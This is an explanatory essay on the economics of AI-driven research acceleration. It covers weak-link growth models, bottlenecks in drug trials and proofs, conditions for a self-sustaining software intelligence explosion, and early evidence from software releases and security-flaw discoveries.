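In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Charles Jones uses computers to show how weak links limit growth. The owner of a desktop computer has about 100 million times as many transistors as people had in the 1970s, but nobody is 100 million times as productive, because people still have to decide which calculation to run. In a talk in May 2026, he said unlimited software would make the United States just 2 percent richer.

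Jones and Christopher Tonetti derive that figure in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026). If a set of tasks accounts for a share v of national income, and machines become infinitely productive at those tasks while everything else stays the same, output is multiplied by

(1 ÷ (1 − v))^(σ/(1−σ))

Software accounts for about 2 percent of American output. Unlimited software would therefore raise output by less than 1 percent at a σ of 0.3, the value the paper mainly uses, by 2 percent at 0.5, and by about 6 percent at 0.75. All cognitive work makes up a third of output, by the paper's estimate, and an unlimited supply of it would raise output by just under a fifth at 0.3 and more than triple it at 0.75. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), an account of Jones's published article, reports another of his calculations, in which output rises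 by only 19 percent even when AI replaces half of all inputs.

These calculations leave out anything new that people would do with free software, including research. So Jones and Tonetti also simulate an economy in which automation produces ideas and ideas produce more automation. For new ideas, they set β at 3, close to the estimate by Bloom and colleagues.

| | AI continues past automation | All machines improve as fast as computers have |
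|---|---|---|
| Growth at the start | 2.0% a year | 4.2% a year |
| Growth later | 2.5% in 2075 | Nearly 10% in 2040 |
| Income per person | 13% above the old trend in 2060 | Infinite before 2060, unless only people can do some essential tasks |

The outcome depends on the last few tasks left to automate. If machines never learn to do 5 percent of all tasks, infinite productivity at the rest eventually multiplies output by about 3.6, given an elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) of 0.3. Growth then slows to the rate at which people get better at the remaining tasks, which is 0.5 percent a year in the simulation.

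Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT when machines had taken over each task, and they call this measurement "heroic". By this measure, machines did a third of tasks in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023. The paper is a draft, and its results are still changing. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), a reply from July, quotes 13 percent growth in 2040 in the fast case.

The philosopher Magnus Vinding also expects progress to stay gradual, but he argues from history. He distinguishes the ability to think from the ability to achieve goals. Reaching the moon, for example, also takes factories, instruments and fuel. Human brains have hardly changed in 20,000 years, while human achievements have grown enormously, so he credits the growth to culture and to the tools of a whole civilization. He adds that computers have surpassed people at more and more tasks while world economic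 growth has slowed from over 5 percent a year in the 1960s to about 3 percent in the 2010s.

The argument about brains is weaker than it first appears. Brainpower per person did not change, so it cannot explain past growth. That also means the past gives no evidence of what a large increase would do. The argument about computers is stronger, although until recently computers did narrow tasks and people had to connect them.

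In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), Dominic Coey criticizes the assumptions behind Jones and Tonetti's simulations. He has several objections:

- New ideas in the model improve machines across all tasks, whereas companies have strong reasons to aim research at bottlenecks.
- The model does not separate ideas about AI from other ideas, so AI cannot specifically improve itself.
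- Decades of past data may not describe the years ahead, because AI could change how well researchers use earlier work and divide new work.
- AI may amount to a new supply of digital workers, which could grow much faster than the human workforce.
- Within each task, people and machines can only replace each other, but AI could also make a nurse or an electrician more productive.

The first objection is less damaging than it seems, because companies had the same reasons to automate expensive work throughout the period that Jones and Tonetti measured. The objection still matters if AI also makes companies better at automating that work. The last objection seems to me the hardest to answer, because it applies even to tasks that machines never take over. Coey concedes that he has not built an alternative model.

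Bayesian Investor mainly disagrees with Jones and Tonetti about timing. The post predicts robots that can do general labor about as well as a typical person by around 2030 and growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040, with energy and similar limits replacing human labor as the weak links. It bases these predictions partly on METR's measurements of the length of tasks AI can complete, but those are computer tasks, and progress on them may not carry over to physical work such as wiring a house. Charles Jones points out that self-driving cars are still spreading more than 20 years after completing a desert race in 2005.

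### From an idea to an approved drug

A promising idea is often only the start of research. In *AI in Research & Development* (2026), a talk at the San Francisco Fed, Benjamin Jones compares research to a long hallway of closed doors. Google DeepMind's AI system GNoME proposed ten times as many stable materials as people had known, which he likens to labeling the doors. Someone still has to find out whether each material is useful.

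To design a cancer drug, researchers first look for a mutation that drives the disease and work out what the affected protein does. Then they need a compound that blocks that protein without doing too much harm. In *How to Improve R&D Productivity* (2010), Steven Paul and colleagues at the drug company Eli Lilly estimated how long a typical drug takes to develop after researchers choose a target, the molecule in the body that the drug should act on. The table's last column is a rough judgment of what faster thinking could shorten.

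| Step | Years | What faster thinking could shorten |
|---|---|---|
| Find a compound that acts on the target | 1 | Much of the search |
| Improve it until it is fit to test as a drug | 3.5 | The choice of compounds, but not making and testing them |
| Test its safety in animals | 1 | Planning and analysis |
| Phase I: test its safety in a few people | 1.5 | Planning and analysis |
| Phase II: test whether it works in patients | 2.5 | Planning, finding patients and analysis |
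| Phase III: confirm this in a large group | 2.5 | Planning, finding patients and analysis |
| Review by regulators and launch | 1.5 | Preparing and reading the application |

The total is 13.5 years. If the first two steps took no time, nine years would remain, and a drug would arrive 1.5 times as fast. If review and launch were also instant, it would arrive 1.8 times as fast, so even infinitely fast thinking would not double the speed as long as the tests stay the same.

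But better thinking could greatly increase the number of successful drugs, though each would still take about as long to develop. Paul and colleagues estimate that only 34 percent of drugs pass Phase II, and about 12 percent of those that enter Phase I reach the market. If a better understanding of disease doubled the Phase II success rate, companies could get twice as many new drugs from the same number entering trials, provided they could pay for twice as many Phase III trials.

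Both sides can use these failures as evidence. Companies choose drugs carefully before spending money on Phase II, so Kelly could say that existing knowledge is not enough to predict what works in a patient. Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that people have failed to learn what the existing data show. They cite Einstein, whose theory of general relativity matched old observations of Mercury's orbit before astronomers tested it with new observations during the 1919 eclipse. However, Einstein had precise measurements of a fairly simple system, and a patient is much more complicated.

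A better idea can also shorten a trial. Imatinib, a leukemia drug, reached the American market in May 2001, less than three years after the first patient received it. It blocks the one abnormal protein that drives the disease, and nearly all patients on an adequate dose in the first trial responded. An effect that large becomes obvious quickly and in few patients. Most cancers have several causes, so they offer fewer chances to shorten trials this way.

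### Why a proof can move faster

Mathematical research needs no animals or volunteers. Suppose finding a proof takes two years and referees then take one year to check it. If the author could think infinitely fast, the whole process would be three times as fast. If software could also check the proof in minutes, the speed of thought would be almost the only limit on the speed-up. Benjamin Jones therefore expects superintelligence to multiply progress enormously in pure mathematics and software design, but perhaps only modestly in drug development or particle physics.

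Checking proofs has held mathematicians up. In 1998, Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack equal balls. The proof relied on so much computation that the referees, after years of work, said they were only 99 percent certain it was correct. Hales then led a project to write the proof in a form that software could verify, which took until 2014. Writing a proof in this form is almost entirely thinking, so AI can speed that up as well.

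*Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) reports that AI systems now regularly produce new proofs for open research problems, and argues that other sciences need to remove their own bottlenecks in checking results before they can speed up in the same way. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) predicts that once reasoning is plentiful, the main difficulties will be choosing what to pursue, getting and checking physical evidence, and having trusted institutions that can answer for the decisions. Mathematics doesn't need physical evidence, but mathematicians still have to decide which correct theorems are worth knowing.

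### What money and rules can change

The COVID-19 vaccines showed that testing can go much faster when governments want it to. Moderna and American government scientists settled the design of their vaccine on January 13, 2020, two days after researchers in China released the virus's genome. American regulators authorized it eleven months later, on December 18. A mind that designed the vaccine instantly would have saved at most two days. However, scientists had already spent years working on this type of vaccine and on related viruses.

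Governments paid for doses of Covid-19 vaccine before anyone knew whether it worked, companies overlapped stages of testing that they normally run one after another, and regulators examined the data as they arrived. The virus also spread so quickly that a trial with 30,000 volunteers had a clear result in about four months. No amount of money could produce a result that quickly for a drug meant to prevent Alzheimer's disease, because most healthy volunteers would take years to develop symptoms.

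If machines made thinking cheaper, some money would be freed for testing. In Benjamin Jones's model, infinitely productive machines make progress 2.25 times as fast. The machines directly contribute a factor of 1.5, and the laboratory gains another factor of 1.5 by spending its former machine budget on the tasks people do. The second gain requires that money can buy more of those tasks. If hospitals have no more staff or volunteers for trials, a larger budget mostly raises the price of each trial. Genewein and colleagues note that a field can add computing power much faster than it can train researchers, but laboratories and hospitals also take years to build.

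After a discovery, companies still have to put it to use. *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, published by the Economic Innovation Group, an American think tank, describes research on this by Teresa Fort and colleagues. Using more than four decades of data on American companies, they found that companies get at least as many ideas per research dollar as before, and that an idea helps a company grow about as much as it used to. But growth has slowed for companies with and without new ideas. These findings conflict with the view that ideas are getting harder to find, although the data include patents, which count ideas imperfectly.

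Fort and colleagues do not explain the general slowdown. The think tank suggests that ideas spread more slowly from leading companies to the rest, that fewer new companies start because the labor force grows more slowly, and that large companies use political connections to protect themselves. If so, artificial scientists could produce many more ideas and still raise productivity only modestly.

### Which limits better ideas could remove

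Researchers often work on removing whatever slows them down. Yudkowsky and Soares give the Human Genome Project as an example. It was due to take 15 years and cost $3 billion, but finished two years early and $300 million under budget. Better methods and equipment allowed most of the genome to be mapped in the last two years. Saving two years out of 15 was a small speed-up. The larger gain came later, when the cost of sequencing a human genome fell more than 100,000-fold in about two decades. This removed one bottleneck almost entirely, but drug trials still take years.

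Simulation can replace some experiments. AlphaFold often predicts in minutes a protein structure that once took months or years of laboratory work to determine. Its developers could train it because experimenters had already determined well over 100,000 structures and put them in a public database. No comparable data exist on how whole patients respond to new compounds, and collecting them would require many of the trials that a simulation is supposed to replace. Scientists can get further with simulation in fields where they already know the equations, such as aircraft design, although large simulations also require scarce computing power.

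Robotic laboratories remove a different delay by running all 168 hours of the week instead of 40, which gives them 4.2 times as many working hours. A robot can also handle many more samples than a person. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* describes how automated checking could turn physical experiments into services that software orders directly. But many human cells still take about a day to divide in a robotic laboratory. Robots therefore help most when researchers can run many experiments at once, and least when each experiment depends on the result of the one before.

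Yudkowsky and Soares suggest bolder methods, such as a single bacterium that makes every drug a researcher wants to test, or one that takes instructions by radio. Such bacteria could greatly shorten experiments, but researchers would first have to develop them, presumably through many slower experiments.

For slow diseases, the most valuable shortcut is an early sign that reliably predicts the final outcome. In the 1990s, HIV researchers learned that the amount of virus in a patient's blood predicts how the illness will develop, so they could judge a new drug within months instead of waiting to see who became ill or died. A similar shortcut failed in heart disease. Researchers knew that irregular heartbeats after a heart attack often precede sudden death, so it seemed sound for doctors to prescribe drugs that suppressed them. In 1989, a large trial found that patients taking two of these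 drugs died more often than those taking a placebo. Researchers discovered the mistake only because they counted the deaths.

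## When faster discovery would feed on itself

New ideas once helped feed more people, who then found more ideas, but falling birth rates weakened this loop. Holden Karnofsky argued in *The Duplicator* (Cold Takes, 2021) that a machine for copying people would restore it. Greater output could again support more minds, whose ideas would raise output further. Software that does research would have the same effect, because its owners could run as many copies as their computers allow, without the twenty years it takes to raise a person.

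A loop in which discoveries speed up further discovery accelerates only if each round adds research effort faster than the next ideas get harder to find. Otherwise it can slow down, though I. J. Good assumed that it would keep going.

### The condition

The idea production function gives the growth rate of the stock of ideas as θ L^λ ÷ A^β, where λ is the duplication exponent and β the difficulty exponent. Suppose that research effort L now depends on the stock itself:

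L = c A^s

Here c is a constant, and s is the percentage by which effort rises when the stock grows by 1 percent. Substituting this into the growth rate gives

growth rate of A = θ c^λ A^(sλ − β)

The growth rate rises as A grows only if sλ is greater than β. Since the return to research r is λ/β, the condition is

s × r > 1

In the simplest case, s is 1 and research effort grows in proportion to A. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(λ − β), so it rises only if r is above 1.

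AI software could come close to this case. Let A be the software's efficiency, meaning how much work it gets out of a given amount of computing power. If A doubles, the same chips can run twice as many equally able AI researchers, so research effort doubles. For the economy as a whole, r is about one-third by Bloom's figures, so s would have to be above 3. This is one reason people who expect an explosion usually expect it to start in AI research.

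Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a report by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, illustrates the condition with an imaginary AI researcher who writes one paper a month. After two papers, the software is efficient enough for the same hardware to run two researchers. If the next two doublings take 6 and 18 papers, the three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows. If the next two take 3 and 4.5 papers instead, the three doublings take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months, and the total time never exceeds eight months, however many doublings follow. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but in the second the number of researchers grows faster than the number of papers needed for each doubling.

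When s and λ are both 1, each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. The first doubling in the table takes a month, as in Forethought's calculations.

| | r = 0.7 | r = 1 | r = 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 30 days | 30 days | 30 days |
| Second | 41 days | 30 days | 26 days |
| Third | 55 days | 30 days | 22 days |
| Fifth | 100 days | 30 days | 16 days |
| Tenth | 440 days | 30 days | 7 days |
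| Time for all ten | 4.5 years | 10 months | 5.4 months |

Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times as efficient. At an r of 1.3, efficiency in the formula becomes infinite after a little under seven months. At 0.7, progress slows from the start, but the software still becomes 32 times as efficient in the first 300 days. Duplication makes progress speed up or slow down more gradually, but it doesn't change the value of r that separates the two. If λ is 0.5 and r is 1.3, each doubling takes 92 percent as long as the last instead of 85 percent, and efficiency becomes infinite after 13 months.

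### Estimates for AI software

Researchers can estimate r before machines take over the work by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast human research effort has grown. Forethought mostly uses estimates by the research organization Epoch AI, which measured effort by the number of researchers in a field. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) lists several more, including one for language models by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill.

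| Software | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming (planning under fixed limits) | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.3 to 1.4 |
| Learning a task from less data by trial and error | 1.6 |
| Language models | 1.9 |
| Solving logical formulas | 3.5 |

Most of these estimates are above 1, but the uncertainty is large. Epoch's range for image recognition is 0.8 to 2.4. The range for language models, which matter most here, is 1.1 to 3.2.

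Most of the figures also measure the computing power required to train a system, but the number of AI researchers in the loop depends on the computing power required to run one. The estimates are also calculated as if people alone produced the progress, although the researchers had more computers to experiment with every year. If the extra computers contributed, adding researchers without adding computers would achieve less than these estimates suggest. On the other hand, the estimates leave out improvements that let a system do something new, which Forethought considers more important than those that let it do the same thing with less computing power.

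### How large the speed-up might be

In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) simulated what would happen after AI fully automated AI research. They start with AI that can replace each human researcher in a company with 30 equally able systems, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. They assume that the computing power for AI research then stays constant and that nobody pauses the work to check that it is safe.

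Three numbers determine the result. The first is how much faster software improves as soon as AI takes over the research, which they put between 2 and 32 times, with a median of 8. The second is r, which they put between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2. The third is how much more efficient software can become before it reaches its limits, which they assume is between a million and ten quadrillion times. They reduce r as software approaches those limits.

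In about 60 percent of the simulations, more than three years of AI progress happened in less than a year. In about 20 percent, more than ten years of progress happened in that time. A year of progress here means as much as better software and more computing power together produce in a year at recent rates. Software accounts for about half of recent progress, and only software improves in the simulations, so three years of progress in one year requires software to improve about six times as fast as before.

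Most of this speed-up does not depend on self-sustaining acceleration. If software improved eight times as fast from the first day and r were exactly 1, the pace would stay at eight times all year, giving four years of total progress. An r above 1 matters more for the chance of fitting ten or more years of progress into one. Even then, the software must be far enough from its limits for the acceleration to last.

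Davidson and Houlden call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and put little faith in its exact figures. The distance to the limits is the weakest input, because it rests partly on a guess about how much more efficiently a machine could learn than a human brain.

### Experiments need computing power

AI researchers test ideas by training models, usually many small ones before a large one. Epoch estimates that only about a tenth of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went into the final training of its products. Most of the rest went into experiments. A million artificial researchers could propose a million changes, but without spare chips they could test very few of them.

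To include this limit, Davidson and Houlden combine thinking and experimental computing power in one formula:

research effort = thinking^α × computing power^(1−α)

The exponent α is the elasticity of research effort with respect to thinking. If α is one-half, twice as many AI researchers on the same computers produce 41 percent more effective research. The loop is weaker because a 1 percent rise in efficiency now raises effort by only α percent, so s equals α and the condition becomes α × r > 1. With the language-model estimate of 1.9 for r, this requires α above about 0.53. According to a 2024 estimate, salaries made up only about a third of the cost of developing leading models. If α is also one-third, the loop's strength is about 0.6, and progress slows. Davidson and Houlden's range for r already includes an adjustment for scarce computing power, and one in the opposite direction for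 AI researchers becoming more capable as well as more numerous.

The formula assumes that the elasticity of substitution between thinking and computers is 1, which means extra thinking can always make up for a shortage of computers, though less and less efficiently. If the elasticity is actually 0.5 and thinking accounts for a third of the cost, unlimited thinking raises research effort by only half. Any further rise requires more computers, so extra thinking alone gives AI research a one-time speed-up.

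Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure this elasticity in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), using data from leading AI companies on how the mix of researchers and computing power changed with their relative prices. In one version of the analysis, thinking could easily replace computing power. In the other, which allowed for experiments growing along with the best models, thinking could hardly replace computing power at all. The data could not show which version was right, so the study leaves open both an explosion and an early halt.

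Forethought suggests ways around the shortage of chips. With more efficient software, each experiment needs less computation, so the same chips can run more of them. Better judgment about what to test means fewer wasted experiments. The benefit from software depends on whether improvements found in small experiments also work in large models.

There is some evidence that progress in algorithms also depends on growing computing power. Hans Gundlach and colleagues retrained old AI designs with and without particular innovations and estimated how much each had contributed. From 2012 to 2023, the innovations they studied made training nearly 7,000 times as efficient at the scale of leading models, but the gains that did not depend on scale amounted to a factor of only about 2.6. Most of the improvement appeared only because companies were also building much larger models. If the supply of chips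 stopped growing, new algorithms might therefore bring much smaller gains. However, researchers may have concentrated on ideas that work at large scale because they expected to have more chips every year. With a fixed supply, they could look for different ideas.

### How strong the loop is now

The condition for fully automated research does not show whether today's AI, which does only part of the work, is already speeding itself up. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, measure the strength of a loop by multiplying the elasticities of its steps. For AI research, the product is

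loop strength = r × (effect of AI capability on research effort) × (effect of efficiency on AI capability)

The last two factors together are the s of the earlier formula. A product above 1 means self-sustaining acceleration.

Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score. They put r at about 1, because the efficiency of AI algorithms and the research effort behind them have each grown roughly threefold a year. They estimate that doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's score. To keep the loop going, those 4.5 points must roughly double research effort, so each point must make research about 15 percent more productive.

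They estimate the actual effect at 9 percent per point. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had found no clear gain in engineers' productivity from AI. In a 2026 survey of Anthropic's staff, respondents thought that AI had made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9 percent per point, compounded. At that rate, doubling efficiency would raise research effort by a little under half, which is not enough to produce the next doubling.

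Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is probably too high. It also applies to people's work, and research needs other inputs that AI did not quadruple. If the true gain was twofold, each point corresponded to a gain of only about 4 percent.

But the average over 16 points may understate how much the latest points added. AI systems had little effect on research until they could carry out whole tasks, so each point almost certainly adds more now than it used to. If the whole fourfold gain came from the last eight points, each of those added about 19 percent, which is above the threshold.

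The threshold is at least as uncertain as the estimate. It assumes that efficiency triples each year, but one of the studies that Cunningham and colleagues list finds tenfold growth when it counts every kind of software improvement. With tenfold growth and the same growth in effort, r is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to around 7 percent, below their estimate of 9 percent. Yet effort may be growing faster than they assume, which would raise the threshold again. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run AI for internal programming had grown a hundredfold in six months. The calculation therefore supports only the claim that even an optimistic report of AI's usefulness falls short of the threshold under the most common estimate of efficiency growth, which is weaker than the claim that there is no acceleration yet.

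### When only AI research speeds up

A feedback loop in AI research requires AI to be good at improving AI, but not at medicine or archaeology. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help find better algorithms, from broad ones, which are useful in the rest of the economy. Their condition for acceleration includes only the narrow ones, so efficiency could double faster and faster while the systems improved only slowly at everything else.

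AI research could speed up without speeding up other fields, because software can score many attempts at AI research automatically. A program that trains a model in less time than before has plainly succeeded, and computers can try many such improvements. Other abilities may depend on data that nobody has collected. In the paper's model, the effect of efficiency on broad capabilities therefore declines. Suppose a doubling of efficiency once made AI 20 percent more useful to a biologist and later makes it only 5 percent more useful. Progress in biology then need not accelerate even if the doublings come four times as often.

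Cunningham and colleagues consider a narrow acceleration more likely in the near term than a broad one. They expect it to include other work that computers can check, such as much of mathematics and programming, so it would affect the world outside AI companies. It might lead to a broad acceleration later, for example if narrow systems discovered how to make AI learn new subjects from very little data. Hanson doubts that skill in mathematics and code will carry over to other professions, which is a reason to doubt this step. Even if AI became broadly capable, laboratory work and clinical trials would still limit how fast other sciences could move.

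The same problem can occur within AI research. Suppose that training a model consists of two processes that each use half the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that process eventually needs no computing power, training as a whole becomes only twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt. During the spurt, measurements could show a feedback loop strong enough to sustain itself, but the process that AI cannot improve would then limit further progress. Some improvements also have a natural limit. For example, code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast.

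### Loops that strengthen each other

Better AI also earns money that companies can spend on chips and data. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) worked out the condition for explosive growth when many such loops operate together. In their theory, progress in one part of the economy can help research in others, so two loops that would each die out alone can accelerate together.

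Suppose, for example, that a 1 percent larger stock of ideas in either software or chip design raises the flow of new ideas by 0.6 percent in the same field and by 0.5 percent in the other. If only software improves, its flow of new ideas grows more slowly than its stock, and growth slows. If both stocks grow by 1 percent, each flow grows by 1.1 percent and growth accelerates. For larger systems, the figure corresponding to 1.1 is the dominant eigenvalue of the table of these effects, or elasticities, and growth accelerates if it is above 1.

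These wider loops are slower because companies have to build factories, power plants and data centers. They also depend on other people's consent. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report that local opposition led companies to cancel at least 20 American data center projects in the first three months of 2026.

### Automation and efficiency

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones laid the basis for much of this work in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017). They showed that automating research can produce explosive growth, but that essential tasks machines cannot do may prevent it by acting as weak links.

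This might suggest that an explosion has to wait until AI can do every research task. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues find that explosive growth can survive bottlenecks if automation advances quickly enough. Tadepalli shows why this is possible in a model of AI research with a fixed number of people and a fixed amount of computing power. If people still do a share h of the tasks, total research effort cannot exceed

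number of people ÷ h^(1/(1−σ))

where σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. At his main value of 0.61, halving the share that only people can do raises this ceiling about sixfold. Some tasks always remain for people, but if the share keeps halving quickly enough, the ceiling keeps rising and never stops the acceleration. Progress stalls if the share stops falling.

Automation alone is also not enough to make faster discovery feed on itself. Suppose a company has 100 people and computers that can do the work of 1,000 more. However many tasks AI learns, total research effort cannot exceed that of 1,100 people, because the AI does all those tasks on the same computers. The company can get more artificial workers from those computers only by making the AI more efficient.

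In the model, two returns must therefore both be above 1, and a large surplus on one cannot make up for a shortfall on the other. The first measures how much efficiency gains increase the supply of AI work each time research effort doubles. The second measures how much automation raises the ceiling set by human tasks.

Tadepalli estimates the first as 1.07, barely above the threshold, with a likely range of 0.45 to 2.52. He gets this by dividing the growth of efficiency by the growth of staff at AI companies. For automation, he uses METR's measurements of the length of tasks that AI can complete half the time. That length has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. On his assumptions about how research hours divide between short and long tasks, each doubling lets AI take over about 60 percent of the work that remained for people. After removing the progress that came from greater computing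 power, he estimates the return to automation as 3.45, with a range of 0.60 to 8.22.

Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from these ranges. Both returns were above 1 in 49 percent of them, and the return to efficiency was the lower of the two in 80 percent. He warns that the 49 percent is not the probability of an explosion, because it depends on how he chose the ranges.

The return to automation is the less convincing figure, although it is further above the threshold. Tadepalli estimated the split between short and long tasks from 96 tasks that METR chose for testing AI, and these may not resemble work inside a company. At the low end of his range, each doubling of task length automates only about 30 percent of the remaining work. METR's tasks also have clear measures of success, while choosing a research question does not have a clear one. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics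 of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that the measured task length could rise to infinity without AI matching people in general, because an infinite length would show only that AI could do the kind of task in the test with perfect reliability.

### How long each round takes

In the formulas so far, improvement is continuous, so every small advance immediately helps to find the next. In practice, a company has to design and train a new model, which can take months, before that model can help build its successor. Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time.

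If each round of improvement takes at least some minimum time, progress cannot become infinite by any particular date, because only a limited number of rounds fit before that date. Growth can still accelerate if each round brings a larger percentage improvement than the last. Ord gives the example of a system that improves by 10 percent in one month, 20 percent in the next and 30 percent in the third. Even if this pattern continued forever, the system would never reach infinity.

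People who expect an explosion don't mean a literal infinity, so this does not refute them, but it does affect what the acceleration would look like. At an r of 1.3, the tenth doubling in the earlier table takes a week. If training takes a month, the company would need several doublings from each new model to stay on that path. Small changes to the program that runs a model take much less time, but Ord expects these improvements to run out quickly if the model itself stays the same.

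He finds a different course plausible. AI gradually takes over the work and shortens each round, so growth accelerates. This self-sustaining acceleration ends when the rounds can get no shorter, because a training run or an experiment takes a certain amount of time. Each round still improves the system by about the same percentage, so growth continues at a fast but steady rate until the software approaches its limits and progress slows.

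Davidson and Houlden also considered long training runs, using a variant of their model in which the AI researchers use part of their progress to make training faster instead of making the software better. They still found that more than three years of progress in one year was quite possible. This is compatible with Ord's argument, since making a few years of progress in one year does not require the generation time to approach zero.

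### What would settle the dispute

Some of the disagreement comes from asking different questions. Forethought asks what happens after AI has taken over all AI research, and thinks acceleration is likely. Cunningham and colleagues ask how strong the loop is while people still do much of the work, and find it too weak on their main figures. Both can be right, because automating the remaining tasks would strengthen the loop. In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60 percent chance that an AI able to build its own successor will exist by the end of 2028. Even if such an AI is built, progress would accelerate only if each successor were enough of an improvement.

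The main remaining disagreements are about how fast efficiency is rising for a given research effort and how far thinking can replace experiments. Tadepalli considers the rate of efficiency progress the most valuable thing to measure. In his simulations, an explosion never occurred in the fifth of runs with the slowest efficiency progress, but it did in 85 percent of the fifth with the fastest. Knowing this rate would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about the outcome, compared with 24 percent for all his other inputs together. The rate also determines whether Cunningham's threshold is closer to 15 percent or 7 percent.

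But Tadepalli's model leaves out experimental computing power, so it cannot show how much knowing that limit would help. Past efficiency growth doesn't isolate the limit either, because companies were adding researchers and chips at the same time. The most informative measurement would be how much faster efficiency improves when a company adds AI researchers but no computing power for experiments. The shortage of chips would be a minor problem if doubling the AI researchers nearly doubled the pace. If it hardly changed the pace, a high r from the past would be little help in predicting what happens when chips are scarce.

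Cunningham and colleagues propose an experiment of this kind, in which a company would randomly give its teams different amounts of labor and computing power. To save money, it could vary AI labor instead of human labor. A cheaper but weaker method is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. Outsiders cannot do this with public information, because AI companies do not publish how much they spend running AI for research.

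Ord argues that a single result would not be enough, because a loop can grow stronger or weaker over time. He suggests that companies might also have to report how long each generation takes to train. If efficiency improved faster and faster on fixed computing power while training times kept falling, that would be much better evidence of self-sustaining acceleration than a year of rapid progress in which the company also doubled its supply of chips.

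## What AI has done to the pace of research so far

Within about two years, AI has multiplied the amount of work people can do in programming and a few other fields. If the argument is right, discovery should have sped up there too. Testing this requires measuring both the extra effort and the discoveries, and most studies measure only one. If a study measures only discoveries and finds no increase, the extra effort may have achieved little, or there may have been little of it.

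### From lines of code to finished software

The economists Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang measured AI's effect at successive stages of software production. According to Brand's *Where is the acceleration of science?* (2026), they found that AI increased lines of code more than tenfold but had a far smaller effect on releases, the finished versions that programmers publish. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026) reports that coding activity rose by up to 180 percent and releases by 30 percent, with no matching rise in downloads.

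If coding activity is 2.8 times as high and releases are 1.3 times as high, the elasticity of releases with respect to coding activity is about 0.25. At that rate, ten times as much coding would yield only 1.8 times as many releases. The elasticity may be somewhat higher, because 2.8 is the top of the range for activity.

Part of the gap arises because somebody has to review code before it goes into a product. A March 2026 research update in METR's *Notes* found that maintainers of software projects would reject about half of the changes by recent AI agents that passed automatic tests. A commenter on Hanson's post at Overcoming Bias says that if AI rewrote a company's shared code to run three times as fast, colleagues might still refuse it because they would first have to understand and trust it.

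More work per hour has therefore produced more finished software, but the number of releases has grown much less than the amount of code. Releases are also a poor measure of discovery, since most contain no new idea.

### Security flaws and faster algorithms

For METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush looked at discoveries directly, checking public records of new results for a change of pace around January 2026. They used AI agents to gather and analyze the data, and they warn that some mistakes probably remain.

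The clearest change was in vulnerabilities, software flaws that an attacker could exploit. The table covers two widely used pieces of internet software (cURL and OpenSSL), a web browser and Microsoft's products. Its fourth column shows what would happen if the pace of early 2026 continued all year.

| Software | Flaws in 2025 | Flaws in 2026 so far | Yearly pace compared with 2025 | Credited to AI in 2026 |
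|---|---|---|---|---|
| cURL | 9 | 36 by June 24 | 8 times | 15 |
| OpenSSL | 6 | 39 by August 5 | 11 times | 18 to 27 |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 by August 4 | 2.8 times | 37 |
| Microsoft | 1,243 | 1,927 by August 11 | 2.5 times | 26 |

AI is credited with only a small part of the rise at Firefox and Microsoft. Some finders may not mention that they used it, and some of the rise may come from companies spending more on security because they fear AI attackers. The extra flaws also seem to matter less on average. At cURL, 12 of the 15 flaws credited to AI were low severity, compared with 10 of the other 21. Across all software, the number of newly reported flaws grew by 45 percent in the first half of 2026 over the previous six months, while the number known to have been used by attackers grew by 10 percent. That gap may narrow, because attackers often take months or years to exploit a flaw.

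Even so, this is the best public evidence that more artificial thinkers make more discoveries. Copies of a model are well suited to finding flaws because there are many programs to search and a working attack proves that a flaw is real. Anthropic alone offered up to $100 million worth of AI use for finding and fixing flaws, but nobody has measured how much the effort rose, so the figures do not give an elasticity.

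Algorithms did not show the same change, although computers can check them just as easily. Cunningham and Rush tracked seven long-running records, including the strength of the chess program Stockfish, the speed of a commercial planning program and the time it takes to train a small language model. Progress did not clearly speed up in any of them. Stockfish has gained about 50 rating points a year since 2013, and the only change credited to a language model made it 0.6 percent faster. Five contributions to the contest to train a small language model quickly came from AI, but they account for a fairly small share of the progress.

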